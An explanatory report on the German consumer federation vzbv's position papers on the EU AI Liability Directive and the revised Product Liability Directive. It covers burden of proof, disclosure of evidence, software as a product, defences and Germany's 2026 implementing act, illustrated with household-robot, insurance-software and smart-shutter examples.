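# vzbv on AI liability: the AI Liability Directive and the revised Product Liability Directive

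## The two proposals of 2022 and the kinds of liability they involve

Civil liability rules decide when a person who has suffered harm can make someone else pay for it. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts the laws of the European Union, proposed two directives to adapt these rules to software and artificial intelligence (AI). A directive is a law that sets a result and leaves each member state to write it into national law. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to win a lawsuit over harm involving AI where someone had been careless, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. The other proposal revised a 1985 directive on defective products. It became Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the Product Liability Directive, and its rules apply from 9 December 2026.

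The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, vzbv) answered both proposals with position papers. It is the Berlin-based umbrella body of Germany's consumer advice centres and other consumer associations. It is listed in the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament, comments on draft laws in Brussels and Berlin, and commissions legal opinions to support its demands. It also brings court cases, including an action against Volkswagen that led to what vzbv calls Germany's largest mass settlement. Its *Urteil* reports a consumer-protection victory at Cologne Regional Court over Snapchat's AI chatbot and the use of minors' data for advertising. Both position papers accordingly ask that consumer associations be able to sue under the new rules on behalf of many injured people.

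### One robot, three kinds of liability

A household robot that carries laundry might run into a visitor on the stairs, causing the visitor to fall and break a wrist. Whether the visitor gets any compensation depends on the kind of liability the law applies to the accident.

Under fault-based liability, the visitor must identify someone who breached a duty of care. For example, the owner may have sent the robot onto the stairs although the manual forbids it, or the manufacturer may never have tested whether it recognises people there. According to the explanatory text of the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a claimant usually has to prove a negligent or intentional act or omission, the damage, and a causal link between them. With AI, the visitor must prove the causal link in two steps, first that the breach influenced what the robot did, and then that the robot's movement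 led to the fall. The first step is harder because people outside the company can't easily see why the robot kept moving. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the visitor gets no compensation, even if the robot clearly caused the fall.

In a product liability claim, the visitor has to prove that the robot was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A robot that regularly fails to notice people on stairs would probably be defective, but the case is much harder if it fails once in a million journeys, in odd lighting. The defendant is the manufacturer or a company that stands in for it, such as an importer, and not the family that bought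 the robot.

The remaining possibility is strict liability for risk (*Gefährdungshaftung*), under which whoever operates something risky is liable for the harm typical of it, even without fault or a defect. German law applies this rule to keepers of cars and animals. vzbv's *Position paper on AI liability* (2022) uses the examples of a car and a dog to explain that even a careful driver or dog walker cannot fully control the risk, so the keeper is liable for the accident or the bite. The visitor would only need to show that the robot knocked them over in ordinary use, and that a collision is a typical risk of a machine that moves around a house. vzbv would apply strict liability only to providers of AI systems and professional users, so a family would not be strictly liable for its household robot, although it would be for its dog.

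English legal writing often calls both product liability and liability for risk "strict", and so does vzbv's English paper. In the summary, vzbv asks for strict liability for AI "in line with" the revised product rules, but its main argument relies on the examples of cars and dogs, which involve liability for risk. These demands differ because someone injured by a robot without any defect would have a claim under liability for risk but not under product liability.

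### Who has to prove what

All this assumes that somebody can find out what happened. Suppose the robot's log is missing. The visitor blames the robot, the manufacturer thinks the visitor tripped, and the court cannot tell who is right. The party that bears the burden of proof then loses. Normally that is the claimant, here the visitor.

A reversal of the burden of proof shifts the risk of the missing log from the consumer to the company. vzbv's *Notwendiges System-Update* ("Necessary System Update", 2022) calls for a reversal whenever the consumer used the product as intended. The company could then avoid liability only by disproving the defect or the link between defect and damage, and it would have to pay if the facts stayed unclear. A reversal is still milder than liability for risk, under which a manufacturer would be liable even if it could prove its robot was sound.

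A rebuttable presumption lies between the ordinary rule and a reversal of the burden of proof. The claimant must first prove certain facts, the court infers another fact from them, and the defendant may show that the inference is wrong. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have applied such a presumption to the link between a breach of duty and the conduct of the AI. If, for safety reasons, the manual prohibits using the robot on the stairs and the owner sends it there anyway, the court could presume that this breach influenced what the robot did. The owner could rebut this by showing that the breach made no difference. The visitor would still have to prove the breach and that the robot, rather than a loose carpet, caused the fall.

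The European Commission regarded the rebuttable presumption as the least intrusive of the tools that national laws use to ease the burden of proof. It decided against reversing the burden because it feared that higher liability risks would hold back innovation and the uptake of AI. The draft of the revised Product Liability Directive eased the burden in a similar way, with presumptions and court-ordered disclosure of evidence. In both proposals, much depended on the conditions for using these tools.

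### The proposals side by side

The European Commission presented the two proposals as a package. The comparison below draws on the Commission's explanatory text and, for the revised Product Liability Directive, on vzbv's account of the draft.

| | AI Liability Directive (proposal) | Product Liability Directive (the Commission's draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground of liability | Fault, as national law defines it | A defect in the product, without fault |
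| Who could claim | Any injured person, company or public body; also heirs, insurers and representatives | Essentially private individuals |
| Against whom | Anyone at fault, typically the provider or user of an AI system | The manufacturer first; other companies in the supply chain if the claimant cannot identify it |
| For which harms | Whatever national law compensates, including discrimination | Death and injury, damage to property, loss or corruption of data |
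| Link to the AI Act | Shared definitions; breaches of AI Act duties could count as fault | Indirect: product safety rules help to decide whether a product is defective |

The difference in the harms covered mattered most to vzbv. If an employer's software rejects applicants from a particular ethnic group, nobody is injured, no property is damaged and no data are lost, so product liability does not apply. The AI Liability Directive could have helped a rejected applicant, and vzbv praised it for closing this gap. The directive would have made existing claims under national or other EU law easier to prove without creating a new right to compensation, so the applicant would still have needed a legal basis, such as a national rule against discrimination.

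The European Commission also excluded cases in which the AI only gives information or advice and a human then acts on it. It reasoned that tracing such harm to a human decision is no harder than in a case without AI. The proposal would therefore apply when software rejects a job applicant by itself, but not when a recruiter reads the software's recommendation and then writes the rejection. This would have excluded much of the software that companies use to prepare decisions about people.

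vzbv describes product liability as limited to consumers, which is slightly too narrow for the current law. The revised Product Liability Directive gives any natural person the right to compensation, so a warehouse worker injured by a robot can also claim. Companies cannot, and nobody can claim for damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A firm whose warehouse burned down because of a faulty AI system would have had to bring a fault-based claim, which the AI Liability Directive was meant to make easier.

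The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. It places special duties on high-risk AI systems, for instance on the quality of training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These duties are meant to prevent harm and do not provide compensation to people who are injured. The AI Liability Directive was meant to help injured people claim compensation in court. A provider's failure to meet some of these duties could serve as the fault in a lawsuit, and the records that the AI Act makes companies keep could serve as evidence. The directive therefore depended on the AI Act, which in 2022 was itself only a proposal. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official history of the file, reports that talks on liability stopped until the AI Act was passed. The draft of the revised Product Liability Directive did not depend on the AI Act. It covered ordinary products such as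 toasters as well as robots, and it explicitly listed software as a product.

The proposals also differed in the freedom they left to national parliaments. The AI Liability Directive set only a minimum, so Germany could have kept or introduced a reversal of the burden of proof or liability without fault. vzbv would have preferred a high level of protection across the whole EU, but it welcomed this freedom because it judged the proposed level to be so low. The Product Liability Directive, as adopted, bars member states from making claims over defective products easier or harder than it does, unless it expressly provides otherwise. They may still set their own rules for liability based on grounds other than a defect.

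### What vzbv made of them

vzbv published its paper on the AI Liability Directive on 28 November 2022 and its paper on product liability on 8 December. Different teams were responsible, Digital and Media for the one and Law and Trade for the other.

vzbv agreed with the Commission that existing rules are poorly suited to AI, but thought the proposed AI Liability Directive would be nearly useless to consumers, who would still have to prove fault and could seldom afford the experts needed to do so. It called instead for strict liability for risk, especially for high-risk uses, along with compulsory insurance.

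vzbv viewed the draft Product Liability Directive more favourably. It welcomed the inclusion of software and the removal of both the 500-euro threshold for claims and the ceiling on a producer's liability. But it thought the draft lacked fundamental reform, above all a reversal of the burden of proof and a duty on online marketplaces to pay whenever no other responsible company can be reached.

One of vzbv's criticisms was that the AI Liability Directive could not achieve its stated purpose. In the proposal's introduction, the Commission promises victims of AI the same protection as victims of "products in general". vzbv objected that a fault-based proposal could not keep this promise, because people with a product claim need not prove fault. The introduction's wording is open to that objection, but in the recitals, which explain the proposal's articles, the Commission compares people harmed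 by AI with people harmed without any AI, and does so while discussing fault-based rules. This suggests a more modest aim of leaving victims of AI no worse off than other victims who have to prove fault. The proposal might have achieved that and still left consumers having to prove fault, which was vzbv's concern.

Before these two papers, vzbv had received an expert opinion by Rott in May 2018 on where liability law needed political action, and had called for a thorough reform of product liability in a position paper of June 2021. vzbv draws on Rott's opinion in its case against the 500-euro threshold. If a faulty smartphone destroys its owner's data, the loss is hard to value, which makes it hard to show that the loss exceeds any fixed sum.

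### From the proposals to December 2026

The revised Product Liability Directive, as first published, left a one-day gap. It covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to cover those placed before 9 December. A robot that first went on sale on 9 December would have come under neither. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026", which closes the gap.

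The date on which a product reached the market determines whether the old or the new product liability rules apply. If a robot goes on sale in November 2026 and injures a visitor in 2030, the visitor must still sue under the old rules. The AI Liability Directive would have applied based on the date of the damage, so it would also have covered older systems.

- **28 September 2022:** The Commission publishes both proposals.
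- **12 March 2024:** The European Parliament adopts its position on product liability, a date recorded in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024).
- **23 October 2024:** The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, sign the Product Liability Directive. It enters into force on 8 December, as EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* notes, and gives member states two years to adapt their laws.
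- **February 2025:** The Commission announces that it will withdraw the AI Liability Directive.
- **6 October 2025:** The EU's Official Journal carries the formal withdrawal, according to the European Parliament.
- **4 March 2026:** The Bundestag holds its first debate on a new German Product Liability Act. The existing one dates from 1989, as A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) points out.
- **October 2026:** The Bundestag passes the act. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, gives 8 October as the date set for the vote, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms the result.
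- **9 December 2026:** The new rules begin to apply, in Germany as elsewhere in the EU. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, names apps, other software and AI systems among the products they cover.

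## Burden of proof and access to evidence

When an AI system causes harm, the company that built or runs it usually holds the records that could explain why. The AI Act requires companies to keep such records for high-risk systems but gives injured people no right to see them, as the European Commission pointed out when it proposed the AI Liability Directive. Article 3 of the proposal would have allowed courts to order disclosure of this evidence. Article 4 would have created a presumption that a breach of duty had influenced what the AI did.

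vzbv's paper on AI liability concludes that consumers could hardly ever meet the conditions of either article. One of its examples is an insurer that uses software to detect fraud by analysing customers' faces and emotions. The software recognises emotions less well in dark-skinned people than in light-skinned people. In the example, a dark-skinned customer reports a theft by video, the software marks her report as a probable fraud, and the insurer refuses to pay.

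### Article 3: asking for the evidence

The customer would first have to find out that AI was involved. vzbv doubted that the labels in the draft AI Act would make this clear, because such software runs in the background and its CE mark, which declares that a product meets EU rules, may appear only in the accompanying documents.

Article 3 also covered only high-risk systems. The Commission chose this limit because the AI Act requires detailed records only for those systems, and it did not want to impose similar record-keeping on less risky software. vzbv objected that consumers often cannot tell which kind of system harmed them. In the insurance case, the limit might have prevented the customer from using Article 3, because the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act treated emotion recognition as high-risk only when police, border or asylum authorities used it. The AI Act of 2024 lists emotion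 recognition as high-risk more generally, so under that version the customer could use Article 3.

Two other limits, which vzbv does not mention, restrict when the proposal would help the customer in this example. It did not apply if an employee read the software's assessment and then refused the payment. It also covered only non-contractual claims. The customer could sue for the insurance money under her policy without the directive. The directive would matter if she wanted compensation for the discrimination itself and national law allowed it.

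She would then have to ask the insurer or the software's provider for the evidence and wait for a refusal. vzbv considered this a formality that would only prolong the procedure, since under Recital 17 a refusal at this stage does not count against the company. It is still a small obstacle, requiring a letter and some waiting time.

The next condition is much harder to meet. To obtain a court order, the customer must present facts and evidence that make her claim for damages plausible. vzbv accepts that someone injured by an obviously malfunctioning robot may be able to do this. The insurance customer has only a letter of refusal and a suspicion. To support her suspicion, she would need to know how often the software wrongly flags dark-skinned and light-skinned customers, and those figures are in the records she is asking for. Published tests of similar software might persuade a court, as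 might a group of customers who compared their refusals, but the proposal does not define how much evidence is enough.

Her claim would most likely fail at this point. vzbv concluded more broadly, and persuasively, that the proposal's advantage over product liability was that it covered harm such as discrimination, but that consumers would find this kind of harm the hardest to make plausible.

If the customer's request for disclosure succeeded, the court would still have to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and consider the company's trade secrets. vzbv took this as a sign that the Commission had not been thinking of consumers, because secrecy is a much stronger argument when another company is suing. But trade secrets would not have blocked disclosure automatically. Courts could have restricted access to documents and hearings to a few people, and the customer needs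 only the test results and data that bear on skin colour. Her greater difficulty would be paying an expert to interpret them.

### Article 4: linking the breach to the output

Suppose the customer obtains the evidence and sues. Under Article 4, the court would presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI's output on these conditions:

- The defendant breached a duty of care that directly serves to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
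- The circumstances make it reasonably likely that this breach influenced the output.
- The claimant has proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

The breach is difficult to prove, partly because the insurer and the software's provider have different duties. A claim against the provider can rely only on a breach of certain AI Act requirements, including those on training data and accuracy. A provider that trained its software on too few dark-skinned faces may have breached them. The article lists two breaches for users of the software, such as the insurer: disregarding the instructions for using and monitoring the system, and feeding it irrelevant data. An insurer that follows the manual does neither. The recitals let courts consider a user's other duties under national or EU law, so the customer might be able to rely on a ban on discrimination instead, but would have to prove that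 the insurer broke it.

vzbv stressed the cost of all this. Someone has to analyse log data and audit statistics to establish a breach, and vzbv notes that the Commission itself expected outside experts to do so. A customer would have to pay them without knowing whether she would win.

The likelihood condition is less demanding than vzbv feared. It only requires that a connection between the breach and the software's output be reasonably likely in the circumstances, whereas vzbv thought claimants might need another expert report to meet it. If a provider neglected dark-skinned faces in training and its software then misjudged a dark-skinned customer, a court could accept the connection without a further report. The Commission gives failure to register with an authority as an example of a breach that would not qualify, because it has no influence on what the software does.

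The customer would still have to prove that the insurer refused to pay because of the software's output and not, for example, because a receipt was missing. For high-risk systems, the presumption would not apply if the defendant showed that the customer could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link herself. She could therefore have lost the presumption if her request for disclosure succeeded.

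### When a company defies the court

vzbv's paper does not discuss Article 3(5), which weakens its criticism. If a defendant ignored a court order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court had to presume a breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. Article 4 accepts a breach presumed in this way. If the provider withheld its training records, for example, the court would presume that the training data were inadequate, and the provider would have to prove otherwise. vzbv therefore goes too far when it writes that consumers would first have to prove the defendant's fault.

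However, the rule would have helped only in a lawsuit for damages. If the provider defied an order made before the lawsuit, the customer would have had to sue at her own financial risk and obtain another order. The rule also would not have helped against a company that complied by handing over thousands of pages of log data. And to get an order in the first place, the customer would still have had to make her claim plausible. Article 3 states this condition only for people who have not yet sued, but *AI Liability* (Kullas and Harta, 2024) describes it as applying to all claimants.

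Kullas and Harta, writing for the Freiburg think tank cep, thought the proposal was too hard on defendants. They approved of the conditions in Article 4, which they thought put both sides on an equal footing and deterred thoughtless claims. But they objected that only defendants could be made to disclose evidence. They also doubted that a defendant could easily show that the claimant had enough evidence and expertise, since the defendant had no right to ask her for it. If they are right, the customer would have been less likely to lose the presumption after disclosure.

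### vzbv's demand for a reversal in product liability

In its paper on product liability, vzbv cites a 2018 Commission document that attributes 53% of rejected claims to problems with proving the defect and its link with the damage. The figure identifies the main obstacle, but it does not show how many of the rejected claims were justified, since some of the products will have been sound.

This is why vzbv asked for a full reversal of the burden of proof, not just easier proof. It argued that companies have the relevant information and the technical and financial means to investigate the cause. The EU's Court of Justice had allowed presumptions in some cases under the old directive, but vzbv thought consumers could still struggle to prove their claims.

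vzbv illustrates the demand with the Müller family, whose smart-home system lowers the shutters at a set time. One shutter crashes down for unknown reasons and shatters the windowsill. The manufacturer replies that someone lowered the shutter carelessly by hand. The system's log file could settle the dispute, but the manufacturer refuses to hand it over.

### The shutter under Articles 9 and 10

Article 10(1) of the Product Liability Directive, as adopted, leaves the burden of proof with the claimant. Article 9 provides for disclosure of evidence, and the rest of Article 10 adds presumptions that the defendant may rebut.

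To get the log, the Müllers must sue and present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. This is easier for them than for the insurance customer, because they can show the broken sill and the time set for the shutter, and perhaps a neighbour heard the crash at that time. The court must then require the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate and subject to the protection of trade secrets. Unlike the AI Liability Directive, Article 9 does not require the system to be high-risk or the claimant to ask the company first. It also lets the defendant demand evidence from the claimant, which answers Kullas and Harta's objection to the AI Liability Directive. The court may also require the manufacturer to present the log in an easily understandable way, so the family might not need an expert to decode it.

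If the manufacturer still withholds the log, the court presumes that the product was defective. The consumer should then have little trouble showing that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes causation once the defect is established if the damage is typical of such a defect, and a shattered windowsill is typical of a falling shutter. The manufacturer can still try to prove that someone dropped the shutter by hand, but it would have to do so without the log, which is the best evidence. The outcome in vzbv's own example is therefore much the same as if the burden of proof were reversed.

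The Müllers are worse off if the log no longer exists, because the manufacturer cannot withhold a log it does not have. The court would also presume a defect if they proved an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, but the manufacturer denies that there was one. The court would presume a defect as well if they proved that the manufacturer breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage.

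That leaves Article 10(4), which applies when proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, in particular because the product is technically complex. The claimant then has to show only that the defect, the causal link, or both are likely, depending on which is too difficult to prove. The possible outcomes for the Müllers compare as follows.

| Evidence | Article 10 | Reversal as vzbv proposed it |
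|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer withholds the log despite a court order | The court presumes a defect, which the manufacturer may rebut | The manufacturer must disprove the defect or the link |
| The log shows that the motor released the shutter | The family can prove the defect | The family wins |
| The log shows careless lowering by hand | The family probably loses | The family probably loses |
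| No log exists, but a defect is likely | The court presumes a defect if proof is excessively difficult | The manufacturer must disprove the defect or the link |
| No log exists, and both accounts are equally credible | The family loses | The family wins |

The directive falls furthest short of vzbv's demand when both sides' accounts are equally credible. It also requires the court to decide more questions, such as whether the claim is plausible and whether proof is excessively difficult. Each of these decisions can go against the claimant, who can't predict them at the start of the lawsuit.

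vzbv's demand has a weakness of its own, however. It would shift the burden of proof only if the consumer used the product as intended, and vzbv does not specify who must prove this. The manufacturer's whole defence is that the family handled the shutter carelessly. If the Müllers had to disprove that first, the reversal would not help them. The last row of the table assumes that the manufacturer would have to prove the misuse.

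The directive works better in vzbv's second example. Ms Meier is asleep upstairs behind closed shutters when smoke develops in the kitchen. The manufacturer has advertised that the shutters open automatically when the smoke alarm goes off, but they stay shut, and she suffers smoke poisoning before she pulls one up by hand. The manufacturer blames faulty installation. Nobody disputes that the shutters failed to open, so Ms Meier has a good case that this was an obvious malfunction. If the court agrees and accepts that the delay caused her injury, it presumes a defect, and the manufacturer must produce evidence that the installation was at fault.

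### Disclosure in the German act

Because the directive bars stricter national rules, Germany could not simply add the reversal of the burden of proof to its own act. It had more freedom over disclosure before a lawsuit.

The federal government's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), covers disclosure in § 19 and the presumptions in § 20. Both follow the directive closely. § 20 makes clear that a court presumes a defect only if the company has defied a court order, so the shutter manufacturer's refusal of the family's request would not yet count against it. The draft contains no right to disclosure before a lawsuit.

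The government estimated that the disclosure rules would cost companies about 26,000 euros a year and the courts of the German states about 35,000 euros, which suggests that it expected few requests. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, questioned this estimate in *Drucksache 775/25 (Beschluss)*, arguing that processing the requests would probably take up all the time the government had allowed, before a judge had decided anything.

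The Bundestag's legal affairs committee held a hearing on the draft on 13 April 2026. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), vzbv and three professors submitted written opinions, which are collected in *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026).

In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Felix Methmann*, Methmann (2026), writing for vzbv, welcomed the government's decision not to attach a fixed probability to the word "plausible", since some consumers know much more than others about what went wrong. He mainly asked for a right to information and disclosure before the lawsuit, modelled on the German competition act. If a company refused although the conditions were met, the court would have to order disclosure, and if the company still refused, the court could give judgment separately on this part of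 the dispute. He also wanted the act's explanatory notes to confirm that claimants may sue in stages, first for the evidence and then for the money.

Such a right would matter to people like the Müllers. Under § 19 they have to sue over a windowsill before they can see the log, and if it shows that one of their children dropped the shutter, they have sued for nothing. The AI Liability Directive would have allowed disclosure before a lawsuit, but only for high-risk systems, which do not include shutter timers. Methmann relied on Article 9(7) of the Product Liability Directive, which leaves national rules on disclosure before a lawsuit untouched "where such rules exist". A strict reader could read this as protecting only existing rules, but Methmann also cited Recital 43 in support of new ones.

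Methmann also wanted market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe, to be required to search their files for relevant information and disclose it to claimants. This would help when the manufacturer has lost its records or cannot be reached, or when an authority already knows of similar accidents. Under the draft, the court can classify evidence as confidential, and the parties must then keep it secret even after the trial. Methmann asked for an exception for consumers who pass on information about illegal acts or misconduct to qualified entities, the organisations entitled to sue on behalf of many consumers. Evidence from one family's case could then lead to a collective action.

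DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's 79 regional chambers of industry and commerce, took the opposite position. DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) warns that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and resemble American pre-trial discovery. Companies might have to hand over construction drawings and records of failed tests, and a competitor could use a claimant as a front to obtain them. A court can impose a fine of up to 100,000 euros or up to six months' detention for misusing classified evidence, but DIHK pointed out that many trade secrets are worth more than the maximum fine. Citing competition cases, vzbv's model for the new right, DIHK also warned that disputes over documents can turn into long proceedings of their own.

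DIHK proposed a closed procedure on the Austrian model, in which the company would show its secrets only to a court-appointed expert. The expert would report to the court and write a summary without confidential details, and the claimant would learn nothing new about the secret itself. Under the draft, by contrast, at least one person from each side and their lawyers may see even classified evidence.

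DIHK overstates the danger when it writes that a company that fails to disclose evidence loses the case, because the directive lets the company rebut the presumption of a defect. But its concern about trade secrets is reasonable where a claim involves source code or training data. A court-appointed expert could ease one of vzbv's worries, because consumers would depend less on an expert of their own to make sense of the material. However, consumers could hardly challenge the expert's reading of evidence they had never seen. Such secrecy would be hard to justify for the log of a household shutter, which probably contains little that a competitor would want.

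## Software and AI as products: defects, defences and who pays

The Müllers can use the rules on evidence only if a defective product caused the harm. A shutter is clearly a product. But suppose the family controls its shutters with another company's app, and the app sends the wrong command. Under the old law, it was unclear whether the app's developer was liable in the same way as the shutter's maker.

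The 1985 directive applied to movable things. It covered a program inside a motor as part of the motor, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered programs that people download or use over the internet. The problem was acute in Germany, where the civil code defines a "thing" as a physical object. In the recitals of the new directive, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that the old one led to legal uncertainty, particularly about the meaning of "product".

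Both the Commission's draft and the adopted text include software in the definition of a product. Article 4 defines products as all movables, including software, electricity, raw materials and digital manufacturing files, such as the template from which a 3D printer makes a part. According to the recitals, software is a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A digital service, such as one that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, can count as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

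Information is not a product. If an e-book describes a poisonous mushroom as edible, a poisoned reader has no product liability claim. The case is harder to classify if a chatbot gives the same information, because the chatbot is software but its answer is information, and the recitals do not resolve it.

vzbv insisted that the lawmakers keep software in the definition, because software increasingly causes harm itself. Without it, the Müllers might have had to prove that the app's developer was careless.

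### The case for covering only embedded software

Business groups wanted a narrower definition. In its position paper *Product liability and AI liability directives*, BusinessEurope, the European umbrella body of national business federations, asks for product liability to cover only software embedded in a physical product and, among AI systems, only high-risk ones. It also asks for AI systems to come under fault-based liability, which is hard to reconcile with applying product liability to any of them.

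A reasonable argument for the limit is that the maker of a shutter knows what its built-in software will control, whereas an app may run on phones and control devices that its developer has never tested. But the limit would have produced arbitrary results. The Müllers would have had a claim if the faulty program came with the shutter, but not if they had downloaded the same program from another company.

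Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product such as an app is defective must consider how other products can foreseeably affect it, but only products that people can be expected to use with it. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from that company, although the injured person can still sue the company.

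Free and open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, is exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. The European Parliament and Council wanted to avoid hampering research and innovation. The exemption ends when the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data and uses them for more than improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. If a shutter manufacturer builds a volunteer's free code into its product, the manufacturer, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the code. A family that installs the volunteer's program itself has no product liability claim against anyone for defects in it.

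### The fridge that orders 200 packs of milk

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including several that matter for AI, such as a product's ability to keep learning after its sale and the cybersecurity rules that apply to it. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so.

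vzbv considered this too narrow and gave the example of a smart fridge that does its own shopping. The fridge orders 200 packs of milk instead of two. The owner has to pay for them, but nobody was ever in danger, so the fridge is not defective. vzbv proposed that a product should also be defective if it does not behave as people may expect.

The lawmakers did not adopt this definition, and it would not have helped the fridge's owner. The bill for the milk is a purely economic loss, which the recitals expressly exclude from compensation. The only damage vzbv asked to add to the list was theft, which would not have covered the bill either. The owner would have to rely on other law, for example by bringing a contractual claim against the seller of the fridge.

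vzbv's definition would have made more difference for data. Imagine an app that deletes a family's photos when it should only sort them. The loss of the photos is a recognised type of damage, but the developer could argue that the app was merely bad and not unsafe. A court would probably reject this, since otherwise the rule on data would achieve little. Still, Nicolas expects that courts will have to work out when software errors justify a claim, and vzbv's wording would have settled this point in advance.

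The wider definition has the drawback of blurring the line between safety and quality. Buyers disappointed by a product can already take their complaint to the seller under contract law. BusinessEurope wanted to narrow the draft's definition of a defect because it feared that courts would presume defects too readily.

### Missing updates, hackers and thieves

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. Under Article 11(2), this defence fails if the defect lies in software, or in the lack of an update needed for safety, and the manufacturer still has control, which lasts as long as it can supply updates. vzbv welcomed this because complex software is never free of errors and manufacturers can repair it after the sale. It described the rule as a duty to provide updates. Article 11 does not itself require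 anyone to publish an update, but a manufacturer that leaves a security hole open may have to pay for the resulting damage.

vzbv also wanted courts to consider foreseeable misuse by third parties, such as cyberattacks. It cited a test of 16 smart devices that found 54 weaknesses. The adopted list of criteria mentions only "reasonably foreseeable use". However, the list also includes cybersecurity requirements, and under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party contributed to the damage. The maker of a badly secured smart lock therefore can't avoid liability by blaming the hacker.

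The owner may still get nothing if a hacker steals property instead of damaging it. In vzbv's example, someone hacks a door lock and steals a notebook computer, which as far as anyone knows is neither damaged nor destroyed. If the intruder had smashed the computer instead, the owner would have a product liability claim. vzbv asked unsuccessfully for theft of property and of data to be added to the types of damage. The wording on data even became slightly less favourable, because the final text replaced "loss" of data with "destruction". If the thief only copies the files, the owner must turn to data protection law.

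### When the law itself caused the defect

vzbv objected to two defences that the draft took over from the old law. One of them releases a company if the defect is due to the product's compliance with legal requirements. vzbv wanted to delete it because official rules can quickly become outdated, and manufacturers should keep looking for new dangers.

This defence is narrower than vzbv's criticism suggests, because the company must prove that compliance caused the defect, not just that it complied. If a rule requires smart locks to open during a power cut so that people can escape, and a burglar uses this to get in and wreck the flat, the manufacturer has a good defence because it could not lawfully have built the lock differently. But if the rule sets an outdated minimum for encryption, the manufacturer was free to do better and the defence should fail. vzbv was mainly worried about outdated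 minimum standards, so keeping the defence probably does consumers little harm.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. vzbv admits that companies have seldom used this defence in court. Citing a 2019 report by a European Commission expert group, it expects them to use it more often as connected and AI-based products spread.

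A household robot that continues to learn after its sale shows why. The robot passes every available test in 2027. Two years later, after adapting to one home, it starts to speed up near the stairs and knocks a visitor down. The manufacturer can argue that no test could have revealed behaviour the robot had not yet acquired. This argument rarely works for a toaster, which works the same way in a kitchen as in the laboratory.

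Article 11 limits the defence by also counting what became known while the manufacturer still controlled the product. Once the first accident has revealed the problem, a manufacturer that can still supply updates will struggle to use the defence against later victims, though the first victim may still go without compensation.

In vzbv's evidence to the Bundestag, Methmann also pointed out that the defence covers dangers nobody could recognise, but not known dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent. Manufacturers already know that learning systems can acquire dangerous behaviour. If a court decides that this general knowledge makes the danger recognisable, the defence will rarely succeed for such systems, but if the manufacturer must have been able to foresee the particular behaviour, the defence could often succeed. Methmann did not want consumers to bear this uncertainty.

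Supporters of the defence argue that liability for undiscoverable defects would discourage innovation and could ruin companies. They say a manufacturer cannot prevent a danger that nobody knows about, and an insurer can hardly price it. In reply, vzbv cites § 84 of the German Medicines Act, which makes pharmaceutical companies liable for harmful effects of their medicines even if nobody could have recognised those effects when the medicine came onto the market. It adds that a similar rule applies to products containing genetically modified organisms.

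The comparison shows that an industry built on research can operate without the defence, but it is less convincing for small software companies. Medicines go through clinical trials and official approval before sale, and their makers are often large. The new product liability rules also apply to one-person businesses. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian entrepreneur's guide for small firms, gives the example of one that sells a costing app to carpenters. Such a business would find it much harder than a large drug maker to absorb an unforeseeable claim.

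The 1985 directive allowed member states to exclude the development risk defence, and vzbv warned against giving consumers less protection than before. The adopted directive keeps a limited version of this option in Article 18. Member states may retain existing rules that exclude the defence. They may introduce new ones only for specific product categories, and only if the rules are proportionate and serve the public interest. Germany could have tried to exclude the defence for self-learning household robots. The federal government's bill instead kept it for all products covered by the new act.

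### A fund for the unlucky first victim

By 2026, vzbv had a more modest proposal for Germany. Methmann asked for a fund to compensate consumers whose claims fail only because the manufacturer successfully uses the development-risk defence. The fund would pay the visitor injured by the robot.

Article 8(5) of the directive allows member states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones for people who get nothing because no company is liable, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. The schemes should preferably not use public money. vzbv had already complained that the German justice ministry's draft of September 2025 did not mention this option, and Methmann called the same omission in the government's bill disappointing.

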